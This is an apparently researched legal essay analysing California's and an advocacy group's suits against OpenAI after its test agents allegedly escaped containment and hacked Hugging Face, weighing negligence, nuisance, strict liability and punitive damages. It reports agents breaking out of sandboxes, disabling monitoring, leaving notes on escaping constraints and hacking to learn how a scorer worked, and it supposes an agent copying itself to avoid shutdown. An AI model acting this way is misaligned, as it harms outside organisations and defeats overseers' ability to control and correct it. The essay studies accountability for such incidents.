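Briefing regulators on AI safety fits LASST's mission, but LASST is a legal advocacy group, so OpenAI can ask whether the hours it spent studying the attack were groundwork for the complaint. The doctors' association was also resisting a policy aimed at its own members, whereas LASST was explaining an attack on another organisation. If a court accepted LASST's hours, almost any advocacy group that responded to an AI incident could sue over it. Supporters of enforcement would welcome this because victims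 often stay silent, but a judge may see it as a reason to read the precedent narrowly.

LASST seeks no damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not let private plaintiffs recover. It asks for its lawyers' fees and an injunction barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through agents that OpenAI develops, deploys, modifies or uses. It also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

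An order not to break into computers would have some effect even though the law already forbids it, because a company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and a judge can penalise it without a new lawsuit. But the proposed order contains the word "knowingly", so OpenAI could answer the next escape with the same argument about knowledge. An order to change how the company tests its systems would do more to prevent an escape, though a judge would find it harder to write and supervise.

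OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". It has not publicly said which element of the claim it thinks fails. Whitmer believes that the same law would apply to incidents at other AI companies, so a ruling on knowledge or standing would matter to them too.

### California's suit and OpenAI's promises

The Attorney General does not have LASST's problem with standing, because California law authorises him to sue on behalf of the public. His complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as LASST's does, and leaves room for 100 more defendants that the state may identify later.

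Part of his unfair competition claim resembles LASST's, since he too alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without authorisation. The rest concerns what OpenAI told the public. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI promised:

- strict control and constant oversight of its experimental sessions;
- robust monitoring of its models;
- secure test environments, strong enough to stop the models from breaking out and doing damage;
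- appropriate safeguards throughout development.

He alleges that these promises misled people because OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also cites the company's later disclosures, including its report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

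This may be the state's strongest claim, because it does not depend on what any agent or employee knew about Hugging Face. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a public prosecutor must show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, but does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that any particular customer relied on the statement. The state can compare OpenAI's promises with the company's own chronology. For example, a promise of constant oversight is hard to reconcile with LASST's claim that agents gained administrator control of an internal service on 26 June, nine days before OpenAI says responders found out.

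The exact wording of each promise will matter, because courts tend to treat a phrase such as "robust monitoring" as a vague boast, while a statement that a test environment has no internet access is either true or false. The Attorney General says that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him show that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI can cite the same warnings as evidence that it did not hide the danger. The state could reasonably reply that the public could not learn from a warning about what criminals may do with AI that OpenAI's own tests might escape its control.

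### Testing as a public nuisance

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right or interest shared by a community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. In California, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people at once, and public authorities can sue to stop it.

The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe development, training and testing put everyone who depends on a connected computer at risk, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A nuisance claim suits this danger because the risk is spread over millions of people, none of whom could individually show a loss, and because a court can act against a nuisance before the next intrusion happens.

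OpenAI has at least three answers. The simplest is that its agents entered the systems of only a limited set of organisations, and most internet users suffered no harm. The state has to persuade a judge that exposure to a risk is itself an interference with a public right. American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance applies. California's courts held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance to the marketing of prescription opioids, and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

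OpenAI can also dispute the balance between harm and value. Tests without safeguards show developers what a model could do in the wrong hands, and a developer that stopped running them would release models without knowing this. OpenAI has a good case if the only alternative is not to run such tests. The state instead asks what society gains from running them in a weak environment rather than a secure one. That is the better comparison, because OpenAI could have measured the same abilities in a properly closed environment with some extra money and time.

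Finally, OpenAI can argue that an injunction would have little left to stop. It ended the evaluation in July and retired the research model, and it says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. If a judge finds that these measures work, the case for an injunction weakens. The state argues that the danger continues, citing the incidents that came to light after July and the October report about disabled monitoring.

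### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

The state seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property obtained through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

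The size of the penalty depends on what a judge counts as one violation. If each of the 80 losses of control that the state alleges were a violation by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a small sum for a large developer. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed were a violation, also by both defendants, the total would be about $88 million. The state has not proposed either way of counting violations, and a judge might well reject both.

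The total penalty could be larger if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each communication. Judges also consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, so OpenAI's disclosures and repairs could lower the amount per violation. Profits are harder to calculate, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell brought in no revenue of its own.

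### What a victim would have to prove in negligence

Neither suit seeks compensation for a victim. Hugging Face or another injured organisation seeking compensation would probably sue for negligence, where it would not have to prove that OpenAI knew of the intrusion. The main disputes would be over whether the harm was foreseeable and whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

Under the law, the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the particular victim or the exact sequence of events. Fifteen state attorneys general described some of the early warnings in a 3 August letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Citing press reports, they wrote that an agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the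 volume of data from simultaneous evaluations.

The letter came before OpenAI's technical report, which confirmed that agents had left notes and gave the more damaging dates. By 7 July the company had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service. It was also running a test of how well a model could break into computers. A developer in that position could hardly argue that a break-in was an unforeseeable kind of harm.

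OpenAI's best reply is that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped how significant the earlier message board was. That may be true, but it would probably not help much in a negligence case, which depends on what a reasonable developer would have known. A company also generally cannot plead ignorance of what its own security staff learned at work. The argument could even count against OpenAI, because a careful company makes sure such warnings reach the people who can stop a test.

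Reasonable care is harder to define without settled standards for AI. A US judge, Learned Hand, suggested a general formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under it, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers that probability.

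Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a test environment thoroughly would cost $1 million in staff time and delay, and that an escape would cause $20 million of harm. If the check would lower the chance of an escape by one percentage point, it would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, and a reasonable developer might skip it. If agents have already escaped twice and the check would lower the chance by 30 points, it would prevent $6 million of expected harm, and skipping it would be careless. Earlier warnings therefore raise the level of care that the law expects, as well as proving that the harm was foreseeable.

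On this reasoning, a careful developer would itself try to break out of the test environment before running a capable agent there without safeguards. During the run, someone with the authority to stop it would be watching. After an escape, the developer would not restart until it had closed the route and tested the repair. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after it took the compromised service offline, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. It can say it believed it had dealt with the problem, but a court would want to know what it had done to check.

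OpenAI also argues that the state has singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This argument has some weight in negligence, where common practice is evidence of what is reasonable. OpenAI could say that it did what its competitors did. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

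But a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats argued that few tugs carried working radios to receive storm warnings. Hand, who wrote that decision too, held them liable for barges lost in a storm, because a radio was cheap and would have saved the cargo. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also differ from OpenAI's because they were caused by misconfigured environments, whereas OpenAI had watched its agents defeat its barriers and then resumed testing.

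Disclosing and fixing a problem does not cancel a company's liability for harm already done, nor does it count as a confession. California's rules of evidence stop a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence, so that companies do not delay repairs for fear of a lawsuit. OpenAI's promise of "more isolated" test environments would therefore not prove that the old ones were inadequate.

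### Which losses count

A victim who proves carelessness may still recover little. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away. The businesses could not recover because their loss was purely financial, with no personal injury or property damage. An intrusion often causes the same kind of loss, such as sales lost while a website is down or staff time spent changing passwords.

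Deleted records are a better basis for a claim because their owner can argue that the agent damaged property, though courts have not settled whether data counts as property for this purpose. A claim over copied code is harder, since the owner keeps the original and may struggle to put a price on the lost secrecy. A Hugging Face user whose private file the agents copied might have no financial loss.

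Section 502, the hacking statute, covers more losses than negligence law does. An owner who sues under it can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered, damaged or deleted anything, which is often the largest expense after a break-in. However, the owner must prove that the defendant acted knowingly. A negligence claim requires less proof about the developer's state of mind, but it excludes many of the losses. If the developer was merely careless, the victim could therefore face large losses with no good way to recover them.

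### When someone else built the test environment

OpenAI ran its own test, but the outside evaluator Irregular had set up the environments that Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models escaped. A developer in that position can reasonably argue that it isn't liable, because it hired a specialist to provide a closed environment and a company is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Someone who hires a qualified electrician, for example, is not usually liable for a fire caused by bad wiring.

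Hiring a contractor is a weaker defence when the work is dangerous in itself. Courts make an exception for tasks that are especially risky without precautions, such as demolishing a building beside a busy street, so the client cannot avoid liability to a passer-by on the ground that a contractor did the work. Running a model without safeguards and telling it to attack computers looks like work of that kind, although no court has decided the point.

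The developer may also have been careless itself. It knows better than the evaluator what its model can do, and it can check the connection before the test or read the logs during it. Anthropic has conceded that either step would have helped it find its problem sooner. A contract in which the evaluator promised a closed environment would not stop a victim from suing the developer, because the victim never agreed to that contract.

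Such a contract does affect who finally pays. If both firms were at fault, California law lets the victim collect all of a financial loss from either one, and the firms can then argue about their shares. This protects victims when the evaluator is a small company with little money. The evaluator cannot use the model's autonomy as a defense either, because section 1714.46 also covers those who "used" an AI system. A developer may therefore recover some of the cost from an evaluator, but it will rarely be able to pass on all of the responsibility.

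### Should victims have protected themselves?

One objection to all of these claims is that anyone who connects a computer to the internet should expect attacks. Criminals constantly search for weak systems, and they will soon have agents as capable as those developers are testing. A thief might have found the same flaw a month after the test agent did, and only the owner can repair it. On this view, compensation rewards organisations for neglecting precautions they need anyway.

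Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have made a related argument about AI in general. They wrote that society should build "resilience" to AI, the way it made driving safer with better roads and seat-belt laws, according to the Los Angeles Times. They were not discussing who should pay for the Hugging Face attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

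The California Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes OpenAI's tests as "unsafe experiments" and argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against them. The comparison with driving supports the state more than OpenAI, because careless drivers are still liable even though people have seat belts to protect them.

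Placing the main duty on the developer is also practical, because it knows when a test will start and can seal off one test environment, while potential victims would have to secure every connected computer against an attack they have not heard about. OpenAI has said that its agents got into Hugging Face's servers through a previously unknown flaw. Owners cannot repair such flaws before someone finds them. But the agents also used stolen credentials, and victims can sometimes prevent that.

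California is one of the states that reduce a negligence award in proportion to the victim's fault, so a company that left a password in public view might recover 80 per cent of its loss. Careless victims would still have a reason to improve their security, and the developer would pay for the part of the harm that it caused. Poor security is a much weaker defence to a claim under section 502, because failing to secure a system does not give anyone permission to enter it.

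### The official inquiries

Outside California, the authorities are mostly still collecting evidence. The 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve 11 categories of records and protect whistleblowers, and demanded that it stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it had them under control. Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for information (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

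California served its own subpoena in October. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had confirmed by 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

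Other cases against OpenAI only partly overlap with these. Florida, which had sued the company and Altman in June, asked a court on 28 September to block the development of models without independent oversight. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over how it designed and marketed ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Those eight suits don't concern testing, but they could produce rulings on whether a developer's promises of safety were deceptive, which would be relevant to California's case.

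The subpoenas matter most for the weeks before 7 July. Internal messages from that period would show who at OpenAI knew that agents had escaped, what those people thought the agents might do next, and who decided to resume the tests.

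## The case that the company should pay even when it was careful

A developer that took reasonable care wins a negligence suit, however much damage its agent did. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks developers of advanced AI should instead pay for the harm their systems do to outsiders, even if no one can prove the developer was careless. According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave in February, he would combine this strict liability with compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and add punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

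His reason is that a developer collects the revenue from a more capable model, while strangers bear part of the risk of building it. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability to a tax because nobody can measure a developer's risk in advance the way they can measure carbon dioxide emissions, whereas investigators can often trace a harm to a particular system. Harm from internal systems can be harder to trace, as when Hugging Face could not work out whose software had attacked it.

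### What a victim cannot prove

Weil thinks a plaintiff suing for negligence may be unable to show what reasonable care requires of a developer, or that the developer fell short of it. Weil's reasons are that developers themselves cannot verify whether a model will behave as intended, and that the defendant holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives the second reason in a leaflet for its own strict liability bill. It calls proving negligence "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few developers' labs.

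In July 2026, within days of OpenAI's admission, Weil applied this to internal testing in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* He thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had acted unreasonably by relaxing the models' safeguards, but doubted it would succeed, given the benefits of testing a less constrained model. He also found OpenAI's precautions "not obviously careless". A month later OpenAI disclosed the escapes of May and June in its technical report, and these make the negligence case much stronger than he supposed. The episode still supports his point about evidence, because the damaging dates came from OpenAI itself, and a less forthcoming company could have withheld them until a court ordered it to disclose them.

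Negligence has a second weakness, which would remain even if every document were public. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would examine how a developer ran a test, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all.

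Strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even when it was careful, matters when the developer runs a test tens of thousands of times. Suppose, with invented figures, that each careful run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm to a stranger, an expected harm of $10. If each run is worth only $5 to the developer, society would be better off without it, but a careful developer that owes nothing for accidents will go ahead. Under strict liability, it would have to count the $10, so it would run fewer tests or find a safer way to run them.

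### Dynamite, tigers and test environments

American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Their main guides are the Restatements, summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, which courts may adopt. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) makes anyone who carries on such an activity liable for the resulting harm despite "the utmost care". The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A firm that blasts rock is strictly liable if flying rubble breaks a window, but not if a pedestrian trips over its cables.

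Courts can extend the category themselves. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, which Open Casebook reproduces, Maine's highest court adopted the Restatement's rule for blasting after homeowners complained of damage to their property. The homeowners still had to prove that the blasting had caused the damage, and the victim of an escaped AI agent would likewise have to prove that the agent had caused the harm.

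Section 520 lists six factors, and *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes the first five in full. A judge weighs them together, and no single factor is decisive. When a developer tests a model by switching off its safeguards and telling it to break into computers, some of the factors favor strict liability and others weigh against it.

When deciding whether testing carries a high degree of risk, a judge should look at the whole test rather than a single run, because small risks add up over many runs. In Anthropic's first search, about 1 run in 23,500 contained a break-in. If 30,000 independent runs each carried this chance, the probability of at least one break-in would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^30,000, or about 72 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide because the real runs were not independent. Four of the six runs with break-ins attacked the same company, and all six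 took place where Claude could have reached the internet.

The known damage from 2026 consists of stolen credentials, copied code, altered settings and deleted records, and nobody is known to have been hurt. To show a likelihood that the harm will be great, a plaintiff would have to argue from what the same model could have done to a hospital or a power company. The developer's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks would support that argument.

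The factor Weil relies on most is *whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk*. OpenAI had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained its models to follow those rules, and placed the models in an isolated environment with limited network access, but the agents still got out. Weil concludes that a substantial risk remains even after reasonable precautions. Haykel draws a similar lesson from a smaller case, in which an OpenAI shopping agent spent $31.43 without permission despite OpenAI's safeguards against doing so.

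The strongest objection to Weil's case comes from a 1990 decision in which a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a company that had shipped a toxic chemical that leaked near Chicago. Richard Posner, who wrote the decision, reasoned that careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. A developer could make the same argument about testing. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that somebody had left open, and OpenAI resumed its tests after watching its agents escape. Evidence that these accidents were avoidable helps a plaintiff show negligence but weakens a strict liability claim under section 520.

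Weil's argument fits better where a model defeats a barrier that its developer had good reason to trust. The flaw that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet was previously unknown, which gives him some support. But a developer could run such a test on machines with no network connection. If that is practical, reasonable care would remove most of the danger. If the test would be unrealistic, and so useless, without outside software and services, the remaining risk is the kind that the doctrine covers.

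*Common usage.* Courts do not treat driving as abnormally dangerous, even though it kills far more people than blasting, because almost everyone does it. Very few companies test hacking-capable models without safeguards, so this factor favours the plaintiff for now. If the practice spreads, the factor could favour the defendant even though more testing would mean more danger. For this reason, Shavell (2024) calls the requirement that an activity be uncommon "a serious mistake of policy" and would let dangerousness alone decide. In an earlier version of the paper, Shavell (2018) found that no other country he surveyed limits strict liability in this way.

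Blasting in a desert is less objectionable than blasting in a town. For software, the nearest equivalent to location is the network on which a test runs, and a test environment that can reach the internet is a poor place for an agent that attacks computers.

The sixth factor, the activity's value to the community, helps the developer because this kind of testing can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it. Its weight depends on which Restatement a state follows. Simons (2009), in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines*, notes that drafts of the Restatement (Third) no longer counted the activity's value as a direct factor. The drafts also reduced the legal test to two conditions. According to teaching materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, the activity must create a "highly significant risk of physical harm even when reasonable care is exercised", and it must not be in common use.

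The doctrine's limit to "physical harm" is a serious obstacle. The term covers injury to people and damage to land or tangible objects, and the older Restatement is similarly limited to "person, land or chattels", meaning movable belongings. Stolen credentials and copied code fall outside both definitions. Even if a judge accepted every other part of Weil's argument, Hugging Face might recover nothing under this doctrine, because its losses were mostly the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. The doctrine would apply much more clearly if an agent disabled a pump and flooded a factory. Strict liability would cover most of the 2026 incidents only if a statute extended it to financial loss.

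The rule about wild animals is an alternative model. A tiger's owner is strictly liable because tigers are dangerous as a species, while the owner of a dog or a sheep is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal is unusually dangerous. The line between these categories is not fixed. A 2015 Washington State case in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* quotes the Restatement's comment that courts might one day treat one sex of a livestock species as more dangerous than the other.

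Weil treats advanced AI like a wild animal, such as a tiger. A court that found this too sweeping could instead apply the rule for domestic animals and hold a developer strictly liable only once the developer knew that a particular model tended to escape. Under that rule, OpenAI would have been on notice from the spring of 2026. OpenAI could still argue that a later model is different, and a court would have to decide how far knowledge of one model applies to the next.

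### If the agent were an employee

Weil's second route to liability focuses on the hacker's conduct rather than the type of activity. OpenAI would be vicariously liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, but an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. Weil considers a change in which legislators treat an AI system as having those duties. The victim would then have to show that the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done the same thing, and the developer's care would be irrelevant.

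Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable when its bouncer works the door too roughly and breaks a patron's arm, but not when he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival, because he is then pursuing his own ends.

The Hugging Face attack resembles the broken arm. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of a high score, and they pursued it by unlawful means. The later finding that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked doesn't change this, since they were doing so to score well. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would count too, because the agent was looking for data for the research task OpenAI had given it.

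An AI system that acquired its own goal during training would be like an employee acting from a personal motive. Suppose it copied itself to a stranger's server to avoid being shut down while doing an unrelated task. Weil accepts that the company would probably not be responsible for this. Treating AI systems like employees therefore covers those that go too far in pursuing their assigned tasks, but not those that pursue their own goals, which many safety researchers fear most.

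It would also give developers a reason to argue in court that their own models were badly misaligned, because proving this could free them from liability. The victim would have to argue that the model was serving the company. Both sides would use the model's written reasoning as evidence of its motives, which Anthropic has found to be an unreliable guide. Courts distinguish the two bouncers because a nightclub can hardly control its staff's private quarrels. But a developer trained the model that developed the stray goal, so there is little reason to give the developer the same excuse.

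Bills in Rhode Island and New York, as Weil describes them, avoid most of this difficulty. The developer pays, however careful it was, if an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended it or was negligent. In an internal test there is usually no outside user. This approach would suit the 2026 incidents better than the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, because it starts from the wrong the agent committed and does not depend on whether blasting is a good comparison.

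### Paying for the disaster that did not happen

Ordinary damages compensate victims for their losses, but they fail to deter when the possible loss exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so it has no financial reason to treat a $2 trillion disaster differently from a $20 billion one. In the most extreme cases, nobody would be left to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases.

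Weil's answer is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. He would use them when a small accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If running the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk would be $2 billion. Each victim would receive an equal share of that, $20 million, in punitive damages.

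That illustration leaves out the chance that the small accident might never have happened. A summary of the proposal, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a fuller formula:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm for which no one could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's actual loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected beforehand from the defendant's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of the harm in N, and EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

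Take Larch again, the invented developer whose agent deleted a seed merchant's database. Suppose that:

- the test had a 10 per cent chance of causing the merchant's $200,000 loss, so CT is $20,000;
- it also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an intrusion that blacked out a region and did $510 billion of damage, of which Larch and its insurers could pay $10 billion;
- a properly closed test environment, at a cost of $5 million, would have removed both risks;
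- EP and EA are equal, so the last part of the formula is 1.

If Larch owes only compensatory damages, it expects to pay $20,000 for the small accident and $1 million for the large one (1/10,000 of $10 billion). It therefore saves money by not spending $5 million on the closed environment, although the expected harm to everyone is about $51 million. The uncollectable part of that harm, N, is 1/10,000 of $500 billion, or $50 million. When the merchant sues, the punitive award is $50 million × ($200,000 ÷ $20,000), or $500 million. Before the test, Larch faces a 10 per cent chance of paying that award, an expected cost of $50 million, so the closed environment is well worth its price.

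The formula also keeps a developer from lowering its expected punitive bill by preventing only some of the small accidents. If Larch found a cheap way to halve the chance of small accidents without reducing the danger of a blackout, CT would fall to $10,000 and the award after an accident would double to $1 billion. Larch's expected punitive bill would still be $50 million. The formula fails only if Larch can eliminate small accidents altogether, because then nobody would sue.

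A court would be unlikely to make such an award today. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which a victim relying on strict liability has not proved. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards above nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and the merchant's would be 2,500 times. Weil's closest precedent is a 1993 decision in which the Court upheld a $10 million award on losses of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But the Court was considering the possible loss to the scheme's intended victim, not a risk to millions of strangers. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, that legislation is the more likely way to get these changes.

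The other difficulty is estimating the risk. Nobody knows how to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the second would reduce the merchant's award to $50 million. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said he expected experts for each side to disagree about the risk and juries to choose a figure. He argued that juries need only be right on average, and that they would know more than a regulator writing rules in advance because they would have seen how the system failed.

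His reply is reasonable but incomplete. Errors do not cancel out when one award can exceed what a company can pay. If a jury put Larch's risk at 1 in 100, the formula would produce an award of $50 billion, but the court could collect only $10 billion. Because underestimates would reduce awards in full but the court could not collect any excess beyond Larch's money, developers would on average pay too little. A developer that feared a ruinous overestimate might still become too cautious, even about tests whose real risk was small.

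Weil's case for punitive damages also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. He estimates that if there are 1,000 warning shots for each uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the limit falls to ten times that loss. The intrusions of 2026 suggest that small accidents are fairly common, at least in hacking tests, but it is less clear that they are warnings of the catastrophes that can't be insured. Weil concedes that the risk in the Hugging Face case may have been small because the agents were pursuing only a good result, though he adds that this narrow aim was the only safeguard that worked.

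### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem that a developer may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Weil would require it before a company uses a model internally, and perhaps earlier in development, since most existing rules apply only after release. An insurer would ask how the developer isolates its tests and charge more if the isolation was poor, so the developer would pay for risk before any accident. A company that could find neither an insurer nor investors willing to supply enough capital could not go ahead.

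Weil said in the interview with Filan that private insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the benefits of regulation, so that sum would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil would start with a low estimate of what is insurable and let a developer prove that it could buy more coverage. Only losses above the insurable level would count toward punitive damages.

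Insurers may not want to cover AI. They make money by pooling accidents that mostly happen separately, such as house fires in different towns, but a fault in one widely copied model could cause thousands of losses on the same day. Insurers also have little experience on which to base prices, and they can exclude AI from their policies. If they all did, a duty to insure would amount to a ban on the activity. Some supporters of strict liability might accept that result, but legislators should make that choice openly rather than leave it to insurers.

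Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability can sharply raise the cost of insuring against injury, and so harm the people it should protect. His argument is most persuasive when the victims are also customers, because they pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. The seed merchant bought nothing from Larch, so higher prices for Larch's products would not hurt the merchant. Without strict liability, the merchant would have to buy its own insurance against Larch's experiments.

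The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, does not address this problem. It declares the "development, training, and release" of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous, which includes work on internal systems. But it applies only to catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the known 2026 intrusions appears to qualify, and the bill would do nothing about the smaller accidents that Weil wants courts to use as warnings. It would impose liability mainly where a developer might be unable to pay, yet it does not require insurance.

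### Who might stop building

Critics of strict liability say it would slow useful work. Weil answers that a developer will drop a project only if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, and that society should want such projects dropped. If a project also benefits people who pay nothing for it, he would subsidise it openly instead of letting its developer injure others without compensating them.

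Strict liability is hardest to justify for safety testing, because the public benefits from knowing that a model can break into computers, while the developer earns little from that knowledge directly. A developer that paid for all the harm from test accidents but received only part of the benefit of testing might test too little, unless it also expected to pay for the harm an untested model would do after release. Weil's scheme would make it pay for both, which would restore much of the incentive to test, but a law that imposed strict liability only on tests would not.

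Open-source developers have a stronger complaint, because once they publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), they cannot recall the model or control what others do with it. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) lists damage to open-source development among the drawbacks of strict liability, along with the possibility that AI companies would move into their customers' businesses. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions, and few non-profit or volunteer projects could insure against that.

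The complaint is much weaker for internal testing. Until it publishes the weights, an open-source developer controls its model as fully as OpenAI controls its own, and can seal off a test environment just as well. Small groups would still find insurance harder to afford than large companies. The model bill spares most of them by covering only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and by exempting universities. A legislature could also hold every developer strictly liable for what escapes from its tests, and decide separately who answers for published weights.

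Developers might move abroad to avoid any of these rules. Weil replies that they would still be liable for harm they caused in the countries they had left, but he concedes that a court may struggle to collect from a company with no assets there. One state's statute seems unlikely to make the largest American developers leave, since their staff, customers and data centres are in the United States.

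### The AI LEAD Act and a system never sold

Several American politicians want to make developers liable through product law instead. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defective product injures someone, even a bystander. Haykel notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, which falls outside this rule. In 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would classify AI systems as products. The bill offers four grounds for liability: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2025).

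The bill seems at first to cover internal systems. It defines a developer as anyone who designs or produces an AI system for their "own personal or commercial use" as well as for others. "Design" includes training, testing and unexpected behaviours that appear in the system. "Harm" includes financial injury, so a victim could claim losses that the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities would probably exclude. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also apply to harm before its enactment, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

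A strict liability claim still fails. The claimant must prove that the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI neither sold nor distributed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A lawyer might argue that an agent distributes itself by reaching the internet, but the model was still running on OpenAI's computers. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the version sold to customers could be free of defects even if the test version, which had reduced safeguards, was dangerous.

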